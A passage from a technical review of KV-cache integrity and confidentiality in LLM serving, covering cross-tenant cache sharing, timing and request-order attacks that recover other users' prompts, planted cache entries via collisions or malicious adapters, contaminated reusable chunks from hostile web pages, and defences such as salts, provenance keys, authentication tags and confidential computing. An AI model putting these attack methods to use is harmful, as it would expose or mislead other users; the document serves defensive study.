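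On a group of four servers with 32 system prompts, about 10% of requests loaded states from the wrong configuration when the router spread the load evenly, but almost none did when it kept each prompt on the same server. With 128 prompts, the rate under even routing rose to 16% because the servers' local caches could no longer hold all the prompts.

Conditions are worst during a software update, when a new server starts with an empty local cache and relies on a store filled by servers with the old weights. In a test of this, all 100 requests loaded outdated states, and accuracy was 73%, compared with 92% when the server ignored the old entries. The models in this test again gave opposite labels, so an ordinary update would usually do less harm, but a fleet that updates regularly would face these conditions at every update.

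All of these integrity failures came from ordinary requests to correctly configured servers. Song and colleagues didn't test a deliberate attack, although the design appears to permit one. If a service lets tenants upload their own adapters, a tenant could train one to produce misleading states, then submit a system prompt that other customers also use. As with a hash collision, the tenant's entry would have to reach the shared store first, but the tenant wouldn't have to search for matching hashes because the texts would be identical.

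### Losing the salt in the shared tier

vLLM added cache salts, which keep users' entries apart, after researchers showed that response times could reveal cached prompts. Because the three connectors dropped the salt, a request without the right one could load a salted user's states from the shared store.

Song and colleagues used this in the timing attack mentioned earlier, in which the attacker tries candidate prompts on a different server. The attacker always identified the victim's prompt from lists of up to ten candidates, and did so 93% of the time from a list of 100. The attack works only if the victim's prompt is on the list, and heavy load on the store hid the time difference.

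If the shared tier ignores salts, cache integrity could also weaken. Separate salts would normally stop a victim from loading an entry that a stranger planted through a hash collision or a malicious adapter, but this protection would then apply only inside each engine. Nobody has yet tested such an attack across servers.

Some software may already have closed the gap. SGLang 0.5.20 kept entries with different salts apart in both local and shared caches, while the older version 0.5.8.post1 did not. Cao says that LMCache's standalone server separates entries by salt and includes the salt in the names of stored objects. This conflicts with the audit unless the two concern different modes or versions, which seems likely because Song and colleagues tested vLLM 0.9.2, a fairly old version. An operator can test for the gap by sending the same prompt to two servers, with a different salt for each,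 and checking whether the second server loads anything from the store.

### A cache key that records how the states were made

Song and colleagues propose a rule for shared caches that they call the KV provenance contract. Let $x$ be the tokens of a prompt and $c$ the configuration of a request, including its adapter and salt. The contract has two conditions:

$$\text{KV}(x,c_1)\ne \text{KV}(x,c_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{Key}(x,c_1)\ne \text{Key}(x,c_2)$$

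$$\text{sharing not allowed between } c_1 \text{ and } c_2\ \Rightarrow\ \text{Key}(x,c_1)\ne \text{Key}(x,c_2)$$

KV is the set of states a server would compute, and Key is the cache key it would use. The first condition requires different states to have different cache keys. The second prevents users with identical states from sharing them without permission.

To meet these conditions, the software combines the identity of each relevant setting into one string, hashes the string and adds the result to the connector's usual key:

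$$\text{Key}(x,c)=f\big(x,\ H(\text{enc}(id_1,\dots,id_n))\big)$$

The encoding, $\text{enc}$, records the length of each field. Without the lengths, adapter "a1" with salt "2b" and adapter "a12" with salt "b" would both become "a12b". The team's version covers the adapter, the salt, the precision and version of the weights, and, where the existing key omits it, the number format of the cache.

Adding these fields to the key can cause two problems. First, two servers may give the same adapter different internal numbers, so using those numbers in the key would stop legitimate sharing between them. Second, the part of vLLM that looks up an entry has the adapter and salt, but the part that saves it may not. If only one of them used the new key, the server would save entries that it could never find. The team therefore passed the same description of the request to both parts.

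In tests on vLLM and SGLang, the new keys prevented every unsafe reuse the team had identified, and servers with matching configurations could still share their caches. Sharing improved in some cases on SGLang because the new keys identify adapters by their contents, whereas the original software treated identical adapters in different folders as different.

The effect on speed was too small to measure reliably, because repeated runs of the same setup differed by about 3 milliseconds. When servers loaded states from the store, the median time to the first token on vLLM fell by 0.30 milliseconds, and the mean on SGLang rose by 0.34 milliseconds. SGLang's slower group of requests took 0.64 milliseconds longer.

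The scheme needs more storage because the store must keep separate copies of states that it used to merge. For twelve prompts on vLLM, four configurations took up 856 MB, compared with 214 MB under the original keys. When the copies no longer fitted in a store of fixed size, the time to first token rose from 24 to 65 milliseconds and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second. An operator who adopted the scheme without adding storage could lose much of the benefit of the cache.

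The contract covers only the settings that developers think to list. Song and colleagues built a checker that changes one setting at a time and reports when the states change but the key doesn't. It caught a setting they had left out on purpose, but it can't test settings that nobody gives it. Their vLLM version also identifies an adapter by name alone, so an adapter retrained under the same name would apparently still match its old states unless the operator changed something else in the key.

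Better cache keys would also not stop an attacker who can write to the store. The key describes how the states should have been computed, but the attacker could put different contents under the correct key, and the connector would load them unless a separate check detected the change.

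## Which users share a cache in deployed services

A tenant who plants a misleading cache entry, through a hash collision or a conditioned cache, can affect only users whose requests can load it. If all customers share one cache, the entry can affect anyone whose prompt matches, but if each user has a separate cache, it can affect only the attacker. Outsiders can't inspect a provider's cache, but they can learn something about who shares it by timing responses, because reusing cached states makes responses faster.

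### How response times reveal sharing

Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models, gives an example. Alice sends a prompt and the server caches it. Bob then sends the same prompt and gets a response a few milliseconds sooner than usual, so he learns that another user has sent it before and that he shares a cache with other users. An attacker would want to know that the cache is shared before planting anything in it.

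In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured how much a cache hit speeds up the first token on vLLM, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an A100 GPU. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process a 2,119-token prefix and 32.8 milliseconds when it reused the cached states. Very short matches are harder to detect. According to OSV (2025), which republishes vLLM's advisory on this leak (CVE-2025-46570), a random cache hit was faster than a random miss about 57% of the time with a one-token prefix and 99% of the time with eight tokens.

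In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the timing gap grows with longer prefixes and larger models and shrinks on faster GPUs. Under heavy load it disappears, because the time spent waiting in the queue is much larger than the time saved. A busy server may therefore hide its users' prompts from each other while still giving one user states that another user's request produced.

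Besides timing, attackers can use the order in which a server answers requests, as in PromptPeek, an attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented in *I Know What You Asked* at the 2025 security conference NDSS. SGLang can give priority to waiting requests that match the most cached text, so an attacker who submits several guesses can see which one the server answers first. By repeating this, the attacker recovers another user's prompt one token at a time.

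In laboratory tests with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, PromptPeek succeeded 95% of the time with no prior knowledge of the prompt, and 99% of the time when the attacker knew the prompt's template and wanted only the details a user had filled in. In one case, it recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests. PromptPeek only reads prompts, but an attacker planning a hash collision has to know the victim's prompt exactly and could use PromptPeek to get it.

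### An audit of commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether real providers shared caches between customers. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and the team measured the time to the first token. For comparison, they timed prompts made of new random letters, which couldn't already be in the cache.

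They collected 250 times of each type and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If $F(t)$ is the share of responses that arrived within time $t$, the test looks for the largest gap

$$D=\max_t\big(F_{\text{possible hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)\big)$$

Without a shared cache, both sets of times come from the same distribution and $D$ should be small. The team set a threshold that would give a false alarm about once in a hundred million tests. With 250 samples of each type, the threshold is roughly 0.28, so at some moment the share of possible hits that have arrived must exceed the share of misses that have by about 28 percentage points.

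The audit covered 17 providers in September and October 2024. It first looked for caching within one account, then between accounts in the same organisation, then between unrelated accounts. It detected caching at eight providers, and seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers:

- Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate did so for a Llama chat model with 8 billion parameters.
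- OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure did so for an embedding model, which turns text into a vector for uses such as search. Tampering with its cache would distort search results but couldn't write a false answer.

OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies had stated.

The audit shows that at these seven providers, one user's request could load states cached from a stranger's request. It doesn't show that anyone could have tampered with those states, which would also have required a flaw such as a weak hash. For most of the providers, a single earlier request was enough to produce detectable hits. The two embedding services needed 25 earlier requests, perhaps because they spread requests over several servers with separate caches. If so, an attacker would have had to plant an entry on many of those servers.

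A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The audit found no timing difference in DeepSeek's responses, although the company's own count of cached tokens confirmed that the cache was working. The same count showed that users couldn't hit each other's cache entries. Some of the other providers where the audit found nothing may also have had caches.

Gu and colleagues also tried to extract unknown prompts from commercial services and failed. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and each guess put the attacker's own text in the cache, which spoiled later measurements. PromptPeek's high success rates therefore don't apply directly to a commercial service that an attacker reaches over the internet. Checking whether a service shares its cache is much easier, and even the largest tests of chat models cost less than $9 each.

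The team notified the eight providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service. Because documentation updates count as changes, fewer than five providers may have stopped sharing.

### What large providers now promise

According to their documentation, the largest providers now all keep unrelated customers' caches separate. OpenAI doesn't share caches between organisations or between the regions where it processes data. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes separate caches for each workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, one project's cached data is never used for another project. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation for Azure OpenAI states that caches aren't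 shared between subscriptions.

| Service | Who can share a cache | How long cached states last |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | One organisation | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours on recent models, 24 hours at most |
| Claude on Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry | One workspace | 5 minutes, renewed with each use, or 1 hour |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service | One organisation | 5 minutes, renewed with each use, or 1 hour |
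| Gemini on Google Cloud | One project | 24 hours at most |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription | Up to 24 hours |

Gu and colleagues confirmed the cache-sharing boundaries for OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models in 2024, but those tests predate the current models, so the boundaries may now be different.

Providers now keep caches longer. When OpenAI launched prompt caching, it removed every cache within an hour of its last use. Microsoft now keeps caches for up to 24 hours by default on models newer than GPT-5.4, and moves keys and values to storage attached to the GPU machine when memory fills up. Google Cloud also writes cached states to encrypted storage by default on supported models, though customers can turn this off. A false entry could therefore survive longer, and states spend more time outside GPU memory. OpenAI's customers can't clear a cache themselves, so one who suspected a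 bad entry would have to either wait for it to expire or change something that affects matching, such as the start of the prompt.

These boundaries separate customer accounts, but a customer is often a company whose application serves many people. A travel company's chatbot, for example, might send questions from a million people to OpenAI under one organisation. Those people can share a cache, and one of them could be an attacker. OpenAI lets developers attach a `prompt_cache_key` to each request, so that requests with different keys don't reuse each other's cached states. It recommends separate keys to stop users from probing for each other's prompts, but the key is optional.

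Weights & Biases, which hosts open models, similarly turns on prefix caching automatically and offers a cache salt to customers who need to keep users or applications apart. When the first member of an organisation signs in to the coding tool Claude Code with a Console account, Anthropic automatically creates a workspace for the organisation's use of the tool. Colleagues whose prompts begin identically could therefore share cached states without anyone choosing to group them.

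The policies cover developers who buy access through an API, so they don't establish whether users of a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT share a cache. Every conversation with such a chatbot begins with the operator's system prompt, so the operator has a strong reason to share the prompt's cached states among all users. Wu, Ying and colleagues' collision attack on a chatbot's system prompt would do the most damage if the operator did this.

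### Cache salts on self-hosted servers

Organisations that run their own servers have to draw these boundaries themselves. In April 2025, soon after vLLM had added SHA-256 against deliberate collisions, dr75, in *[RFC]: Cache Salting for Secure and Flexible Prefix Caching in vLLM*, pointed out that a strong hash does nothing against timing probes and that vLLM had no simple way to limit who reuses what. On 23 April, dr75 (2025) submitted pull request 17045, which added an optional field called `cache_salt` to requests. It works as follows:

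1. The sender includes a salt, such as a long random string, in the request. The salt isn't part of the prompt, so the model never processes it.
2. vLLM adds the salt to the data it hashes for the first block: $h_0=H(\text{start},\ \text{tokens in block 0},\ \text{salt})$.
3. Because the keys are chained, every later key also depends on the salt, although vLLM adds it only once.
4. A request with the same text and a different salt produces a different first key. It finds no match, and the engine computes the whole prompt again.

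Users with the same salt can still share a cache, so an operator can assign a separate salt to each user, company or group of users who trust one another.

By default, requests have no salt, and all requests without one share a cache. vLLM's advisory lists the pull request as the fix for the timing leak, but upgrading alone doesn't separate users' caches. The engine can't identify who sent a request, so the client or the operator's gateway (the server that checks users' identities before passing requests on) has to supply the salts.

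Salts are safer when the gateway sets them. If clients choose their own, some will leave the field empty and stay in the common pool. Others may pick a salt that an attacker can guess, and the attacker could then join their group by sending the same one. A gateway can assign a secret salt to each account and overwrite whatever the client sent. A secret salt also makes hash collisions harder to prepare, as vLLM's random starting value does.

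TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference engine, takes the same approach as vLLM. In August 2025, chang-l (2025) proposed an optional salt for each request that is included in the first block's key.

SGLang finds cached text by walking a tree of tokens, so it has no chain of hashes to salt. To separate tenants in such a tree, the software has to give each one its own root, so that identical prompts lead to different branches. Song and colleagues found that SGLang 0.5.20 does keep requests with different salts apart. Separation matters somewhat more for confidentiality in a tree, because an attacker can detect a match shorter than a block. In vLLM, an attacker has to guess all 16 tokens of a block before the response gets any faster.

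That protection fails when prompts follow a template. Addagada gives the example of a banking assistant whose prompts are identical except for an account number and a month. The attacker already knows nearly every token in the block, so a single request can test whether a particular account number is in the cache.

### The cost of separation, and attempts to reduce it

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. They expect this to keep many of the benefits of caching, because different users rarely send long prompts that begin the same way. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports data that only partly support this. In one collection of multi-turn chats, possible reuse was 31% within a user's own sessions and 9% between users. In a collection of single prompts for various tasks, it was 63% between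 users and zero within a user's own sessions.

We expect the loss from separating caches to depend on which users the operator separates. Unrelated companies seldom have the same system prompt, so a provider that separates organisations loses little. The users of one application all have the same system prompt, so separating them means storing its cache once for each user. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache for a 2,000-token prompt takes up 250 MiB. A thousand copies take up 244 GiB, more than the combined memory of three 80 GB GPUs. This may be why providers separate caches by organisation, workspace or project and leave any finer separation to the customer.

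Chu and colleagues found that giving every user a separate cache made the first token take 2% to 9% longer on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and 8% to 39% longer on the 70-billion-parameter version. Their alternative, SafeKV, treats each new block as private to the user who created it. In the background, fixed rules screen the block for data such as phone numbers and email addresses, a small language model screens it for less obvious personal information, and a larger model checks uncertain cases. Other users may reuse a block that passes, but SafeKV makes it private again if its pattern of reuse later looks like probing. Compared with full separation, SafeKV cut the added delay by up to 41% and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times.

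CacheSolidarity lets users share the whole cache until it detects suspicious reuse of a prefix by several users, and then it blocks further reuse of that prefix alone. It is meant to stop attacks that recover a prompt step by step, by finding one match and then trying to extend it. Pennas and colleagues built it on vLLM and report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with a separate cache for each user.

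Addagada's design, KVGov, keeps vLLM's salt but sets its value automatically. The gateway computes this value as a keyed hash of the user's verified identity, using a secret only the server has. This adds only 1.3 microseconds per request. In the paper's simulation, the salt reduced attack success from 100% to 0%, but Addagada acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works. The simulated version of PromptPeek also compares patterns of response times, while the original attack relied on the order of responses. The better evidence for the design is the argument that an attacker with a different salt gets different keys.

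To recover some of the lost sharing, Addagada suggests adding the salt later in the chain, at the block where users' prompts begin to differ. All users would share the states for the system prompt, and the rest would be private. For a 2,000-token common opening followed by 119 private tokens, the estimated time to the first token is 41.2 milliseconds. This design would save 108.4 milliseconds over no caching, about 93% of the 116.8 milliseconds that full sharing saves. Nobody has measured this on a running server, and vLLM's salt currently applies only from the first block.

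All three designs aim to protect confidentiality, but what they still share is a problem for integrity. A system prompt contains no personal information and thousands of users load it, so it is the first thing these designs would share and also the most useful target for someone planting false states. SafeKV checks for private data, so a false statement about a software package would probably pass. CacheSolidarity turns on its protection only when response times reveal enough to exploit. Under heavy load it would allow more sharing, although a false entry does just as much harm when nobody can detect it by timing. Adding random delays to responses has the same weakness, because it hides reuse without preventing it.

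### What separation does for integrity

Fully separating the cache by tenant is a strong defence against attacks that use only ordinary requests. Hash collisions, ambiguous image keys and attacks like HijackKV can't affect another tenant if that tenant's requests can't load the attacker's entries. Separation also limits accidents, such as two users' images getting the same key.

The protection holds only if the tenant's identity affects every key the software uses. Song and colleagues found that some connectors dropped the salt when they passed states to a shared tier. Position-independent reuse could create a similar gap, because vLLM's salt reaches later blocks only through the chain of hashes, and software that looks up a chunk by its own text ignores that chain. Developers would have to add the salt to each chunk's key.

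Separating caches by group also doesn't protect members of a group from each other. If a company has one cache for all staff, an employee or someone with a stolen password could plant an entry that affects colleagues. If a public application sends all its users' requests under one account, any user might be able to do the same. An attacker may not need an account. If an agent reads a hostile web page followed by a shared document, and the software stores the document's states for position-independent reuse, the page could influence later answers that reuse those states from the victim's own cache.

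An attacker who can write to memory or storage doesn't need matching cache keys. BlockJack changes the block table after the engine has finished its lookup, so a salt can't prevent it. A salt also can't stop an intruder from overwriting entries in a cache store.

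## Measured defences that detect or reject altered cache entries

To catch an intruder who overwrites an entry in a cache store, the software has to check the stored states themselves.

### Digests and authentication tags

The simplest check uses a digest, a short fingerprint $h=H(\text{data})$ computed with a hash function such as SHA-256. The software stores the digest when it saves an entry, then recomputes it on loading and compares the two. If a memory fault or a broken transfer has changed even one bit, the digests will almost certainly differ.

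Anyone can compute SHA-256, so an intruder who can write to both the cache and the digest store can save false states with matching digests. A plain digest therefore detects deliberate changes only if the software keeps it where the attacker can't alter it.

An authentication tag adds a secret key $k$ to the computation:

$$t=\text{MAC}_k(\text{data})$$

Someone without the key can't compute the right tag for new data, even after seeing many examples of validly tagged data. HMAC-SHA256, a common method, produces 256-bit tags, so a blind guess succeeds about once in $10^{77}$ attempts. Brito and Baquero used it to tag the caches their agents sent each other. The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones.

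They also measured accuracy after a rejection. On 100 questions, optimised changes to one agent's cache cut the share of exactly right answers from 47% to 16%. When the system dropped that cache and used only the other agents' states, the share recovered to 45%. A serving system can recover more fully because it still has the prompt and can recompute the missing states.

### What a tag has to cover

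A tag computed only from an entry's bytes would let an intruder swap entries undetected. Suppose a store holds cached instructions for two companies' chatbots, each with a valid tag. The intruder could copy the second company's entry and tag to the first company's cache key, and the check would still pass. A digest of the bytes alone would also miss the block-table faults that Wang and colleagues studied, because those faults redirect a request to another block whose bytes are intact.

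The tag therefore has to cover a description of the entry as well as its contents:

$$t=\text{MAC}_k(\text{model},\ \text{owner},\ \text{position},\ \text{text so far},\ \text{bytes})$$

The server that loads the entry must take this description from its own request, not from the store. If the entry was made for a different model, customer or prompt, the tags won't match. "Position" includes the layer and block number, so an intruder can't rearrange the parts of a valid entry without detection. "Text so far" should mean the tokens themselves or a strong hash of them. The tag then also detects collisions in a weak cache key, because the victim's tokens differ from those used to make the tag.

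*When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeilKV, a system whose tags cover most of the settings that could matter. The tags include the model, tokenizer, position-encoding settings, tokens, layer, block, number format and sharing policy, and whether the data are keys or values. For private text, they also include the owner and a nonce, a number the system uses only once. Each tag also includes the previous block's tag, so an intruder can't join the beginning of one entry to the end of another.

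### Valid tags on bad states

A valid tag shows that someone with the secret key produced the states and that nobody without it has changed them since. The states may still be wrong for the request that loads them. In the HijackKV attack, the server computes the states of a passage that follows the attacker's text, so it would give them a valid tag and later accept them for a victim's request.

If the tag covered the preceding text, the server would detect the mismatch. But it would also reject every harmless passage reused after different text, which would defeat the purpose of position-independent reuse. A more useful tag could record that the server had computed the passage with no text before it, and the server could refuse to reuse any other passage. This would enforce the rule that Ikeda and colleagues follow in their test system.

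An intruder who takes over a prefill machine also gets its key and can put valid tags on false states. Brito and Baquero acknowledge that their check can't detect this. Beheshti and Xu try to address it with a watermark, a faint pattern that the sending agent adds to the cached numbers using a secret key. Their detector recognised all 1,500 watermarked caches and never found the pattern in a cache without it. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 92.4% with the watermark and 92.0% without.

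Each agent holds its own watermarking key, so an intruder who controls an agent could watermark false states. Beheshti and Xu say they address this case only partly. The watermark check is a statistical test over thousands of numbers, so it would probably miss a single flipped bit, which any authentication tag would catch.

An intruder can also get past a tag by copying a valid entry and putting it back later. This does no harm if the tag covers everything that determines the states, because the old copy is still correct for the same text and weights. It can do harm if the tag identifies the entry by a label whose meaning changes, such as "the latest state of conversation 17" or the name of a model that the operator has since updated. An intruder could also restore a contaminated entry that the operator had deleted.

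To prevent such replays, the software must check that each entry is fresh. VeilKV includes a period number, called an epoch, in each tag and keeps a permanent record of the nonces it has seen. Using a watermark key that depends on the input, Beheshti and Xu's detector rejected 99.8% of 500 replayed caches.

### A digest check inside vLLM

Yamamoto and Matsuura proposed a patch for vLLM that uses a plain digest, but the maintainers declined it. Once the GPU has finished writing a full block, the patched software copies the block's keys and values from every layer to the CPU, computes a SHA-256 digest and stores it with the block's other records. It computes the digest again each time a new request matches the block. If the digest has changed, it discards the block and recomputes its keys and values. The patch adds about 100 lines of code.

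In tests, the check detected all 120 bit flips that Yamamoto and Matsuura made and gave no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. SHA-256 should detect any single flip, so these results mainly confirm that the patch reads the right data at the right time.

The engine generated 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference that Yamamoto and Matsuura attribute to noise. But this test could hardly have revealed a slowdown. The six shared blocks hold only 13.5 MiB, which a modern processor core can hash in roughly 10 milliseconds, while a 128-token answer took about nine seconds. The copying also took little time because the test machine's processor and GPU share one memory. The engine handled only one request at a time.

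For a longer prompt of 8,192 cached tokens, the same model has 1.1 GiB of states, and hashing them on one core would take about a second. Going by Addagada's timings on vLLM, an A100 GPU can process a prompt of that length from scratch in roughly half a second with a model of similar size, so the check would take more time than the cache saves. Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest using faster hash functions, which are good enough for random faults, and computing the digest on the GPU.

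The check runs when the engine schedules a request, so a bit that flips just afterwards can still reach the model. A new block can also serve a request before its digest exists. The check should detect the damage the next time a request matches the block, which limits the affected requests to one batch instead of letting their number grow for as long as the block stays cached. A request that has already started presumably keeps reading the damaged block until its answer is complete.

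Assignment validation is the more direct check for faults in the block table. *KVGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to software bugs. It records which requests may use each block and which of the block's entries the engine has filled, and checks these records at five points during inference. The prototype covers all 29 cache bugs in the patch histories of vLLM and SGLang, and found eight more violations. It slowed token generation by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. The tool is meant for testing and debugging, but its permission records might also reveal a table entry that a memory fault has redirected.

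### Why stored caches are often unencrypted

Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) write in *Shadow in the Cache* that services usually encrypt their connections to users but almost always process, send and store KV caches in plaintext, even when they run models in hardware-protected memory. The protected memory is too small or too slow for the whole cache, so operators move cached states out of it and leave them unencrypted to avoid delays.

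In the team's tests with Llama-3.1-8B, encrypting the cache with AES, the standard cipher, took 3,021 milliseconds per gigabyte. Computing the cache during prefill took 3,439 milliseconds, so encryption would cancel out most of the benefit of caching.

However, the AES figure seems to reflect slow software more than a limit of encryption. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that one core of a recent server processor can run AES-GCM, which encrypts and authenticates data together, at 13.9 GB per second. That is 72 milliseconds per gigabyte, about 40 times as fast as the earlier figure. Prefill can also run much faster than in the test by Luo, Shao and colleagues. If it takes half a second per gigabyte, as Addagada's timings suggest, AES-GCM on one core would add about 15% to prefill time, and several cores could share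 the work.

### KV-Cloak hides the cache but doesn't authenticate it

Luo, Shao and colleagues proposed KV-Cloak as a faster alternative to encryption. It treats the keys of one attention head in a block as a matrix $K$, with one row per token, and stores

$$K'=S\,P\,(K+A)\,M$$

$S$ and $M$ are secret matrices that mix the rows and columns. $P$ puts the rows in a new random order for each block, and $A$ adds a secret marker that lets the server recover this order later. The software transforms the values in the same way. Part of the calculation can go into the model's weights in advance, and the rest took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte.

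KV-Cloak was designed for confidentiality and doesn't check whether stored data has been altered. If an intruder adds a small change $D$ to the stored matrix, the server recovers keys that differ from the originals by $S^{-1}DM^{-1}$, apart from the row order. In the tested version, $S$ and $M$ only rotate or reflect vectors, so the error is exactly as large as $D$. An intruder who doesn't know the secrets can't choose the error's direction, but random noise is enough to spoil an answer. Swapping blocks could be more useful to the intruder, because the same secrets protect every request for a long period and one prompt's stored states would decode cleanly in place of another's.

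Yi and colleagues have since broken KV-Cloak's confidentiality too. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible row orders, which was supposed to make the secrets impossible to work out. But if a prompt repeats a single token, the first-layer value rows are identical, so only the marker's position matters and there are just 16 distinguishable results. With enough of these results, an attacker who can read the protected store can calculate the reused secrets. In tests on 3,000 real prompts, the attack recovered every token in every complete block, but not the order of tokens within blocks. KV-Cloak's developers acknowledged the vulnerability on 17 November 2026.

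### VeilKV's tests and costs

VeilKV uses standard cryptography instead. It encrypts the stored bytes with AES and computes an authentication tag on the encrypted data. A trusted component decrypts the data only if the tag is valid. Users can share the states of a public prefix, while the rest of each prompt stays private to its owner.

Yi and colleagues tried to load entries under the wrong model, owner, request, epoch or position, and also altered or truncated the encrypted data. VeilKV rejected all 493,640 attempts. That total is exactly 41 times the 12,040 test cases they used for other checks, so it probably represents a few dozen kinds of alteration repeated on many prompts. The result is good evidence that the prototype checks every field it should, but such trials cannot establish how hard it is to forge a tag, which depends on the cryptography. In further tests inside vLLM, VeilKV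 also rejected every altered entry before the model used it, and unaltered entries gave the same output as an unprotected cache.

The prototype is slow. These are the median times for Llama-3.1-8B with 32-bit caches on an A100:

| Operation | VeilKV, 32 to 63 tokens | VeilKV, 512 to 767 tokens | KV-Cloak, all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a cache | 103 ms | 555 ms | 32 to 33 ms |
| Recovering it | 37 ms | 494 ms | 50 to 52 ms |

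For the longer prompts, recovery is so slow that the cache would be useless. Addagada's timings imply that an A100 can recompute 640 tokens in about 35 milliseconds with 16-bit numbers. With 16-bit caches, VeilKV would handle half as much data but would probably still take several times as long as recomputing. Its speed works out at roughly a third of a gigabyte per second, about the same as in the AES test by Luo, Shao and colleagues and far below what one core can do, so a better implementation could be much faster. Serving software already offers the basic approach through LMCache's optional encryption.

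VeilKV's security depends on its trusted component, which has to hold the keys, check each request's owner and sharing permissions, verify tags, and record used nonces. It also has to reject conflicting versions of a public prefix, so if the first version was wrong, it might reject the correct one. Yi and colleagues simulated the hardware that would release the keys and assumed that an intruder couldn't restore an older copy of the nonce record. A real deployment would need both that hardware and a way to prevent such a rollback. Once VeilKV has put the decrypted states back in GPU memory, its tags no longer protect them from memory faults.

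### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data. Intel's TDX encrypts a virtual machine's memory and detects tampering with it, so even the owner of the physical machine can't read or alter the data. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protected area to the GPU. According to Asad and Grunseid, the two together protect the KV cache in main memory and GPU memory, on the PCIe link between processor and GPU, and on the NVLink connections between GPUs.

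On a single machine, this would cover many of the places where an attacker who controls the host might alter a cache. It might also have stopped BlockJack's physical test, which kept the block table in ordinary main memory. But Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the security, so their work can't show whether the hardware would detect a bit flipped in GPU memory. The protection also doesn't help against attacks that use ordinary requests, because the trusted software itself loads the wrong states.

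How much confidential mode slows a model depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid found that it lowered the throughput of a 229-billion-parameter model by about 3% on eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs and by 1.5% on four. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives a similar figure, 98% of normal performance. Both sources have a commercial interest, since Asad and Grunseid work for the vendor Confidential.ai and NVIDIA makes the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid also report that an unmodified version of SGLang lost 34% to 39% on one GPU, because the GPU had to wait after each step while the new tokens crossed the encrypted link. A patch that moved this copying to a separate worker reduced the loss to under 1% in most tests.

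The loss on eight GPUs also rose, to 14%, when the model wrote only 256 tokens per answer, because encrypted traffic between GPUs slows prefill more than decode. The loss might therefore exceed the headline figures on a machine that handles only prefill, as in disaggregated serving.

Moving caches out of the GPU is slower in confidential mode. The encrypted PCIe link carried about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At those speeds, loading a 1 GiB cache from main memory takes 0.1 to 0.3 seconds instead of 0.02. A B200 might recompute the states in that time, so storing the cache in main memory could lose much of its advantage. Asad and Grunseid advise operators to keep the cache on the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work in which transfers between processor and GPU were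 an important source of delay on an older generation of GPUs.

Confidential mode stops network hardware from reading GPU memory directly, which is the fast way to move a cache between machines. The cache has to go through both machines' processors instead, and Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long this takes. A new standard called TDISP could bring network cards inside the protected area and restore direct transfers, but the hardware and drivers they tested didn't support it yet. Until they do, the software has to encrypt and authenticate caches that it sends to another machine or a shared store.

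Confidential computing can also help establish which senders a decode machine can trust. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* describes attestation, in which hardware proves cryptographically that it is genuine and unmodified before anyone sends it secrets. The proof can include a measurement of the software the machine loaded. An operator could release the tag key only to prefill machines that pass this check. This would make it harder for an intruder to sign false states from a modified server, but it wouldn't help if the intruder took over approved software after it started.

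### Recomputing the states

The simplest remedy is to ignore all stored states and run prefill on the prompt from the first token. This full recomputation removes the effects of collisions, contaminated passages, earlier memory faults and altered storage.

Recomputation adds a lot of processing when prompts are long. In the coding-agent trace mentioned earlier, recomputing everything at each turn would mean processing about 60 times as many tokens.

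A short system prompt that thousands of users share is a better candidate for recomputation. Addagada's timings imply that recomputing a 2,000-token prompt once a minute would take about 0.2% of one A100's time. Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest recomputing cached blocks after a fixed lifetime, which would limit the duration of any damage and would not require digests. The operator should replace the old copy directly rather than let it expire, because an attacker with a colliding prompt could otherwise try to submit it before the next genuine request.

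Operators can't reliably detect tampering by recomputing an entry and comparing the digests, because GPU rounding can vary between runs. When Yi and colleagues ran an unprotected vLLM server twice with prefix caching on, the output matched for only 555 of 602 prompts. A comparison that allowed for small numerical differences, as it would have to, could still detect states computed from a different text but might miss a flipped low-order bit.

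### How the defences compare

In the table, "tested" means researchers tried the defence against that kind of failure or a simulation of it. The other entries are inferences from how each defence works.

| Defence | Colliding cache keys | Contaminated chunks | Memory faults | Altered storage or transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 cache keys | Stops them | No effect | No effect | No effect |
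| Separate salt for each tenant | Stops them between tenants | Stops them between tenants if every chunk's key includes the salt | No effect | No effect |
| Cache keys that follow Song and colleagues' contract | Only with a strong hash | No effect unless the key includes the earlier text | No effect | Stops mix-ups between configurations (tested), but not overwriting |
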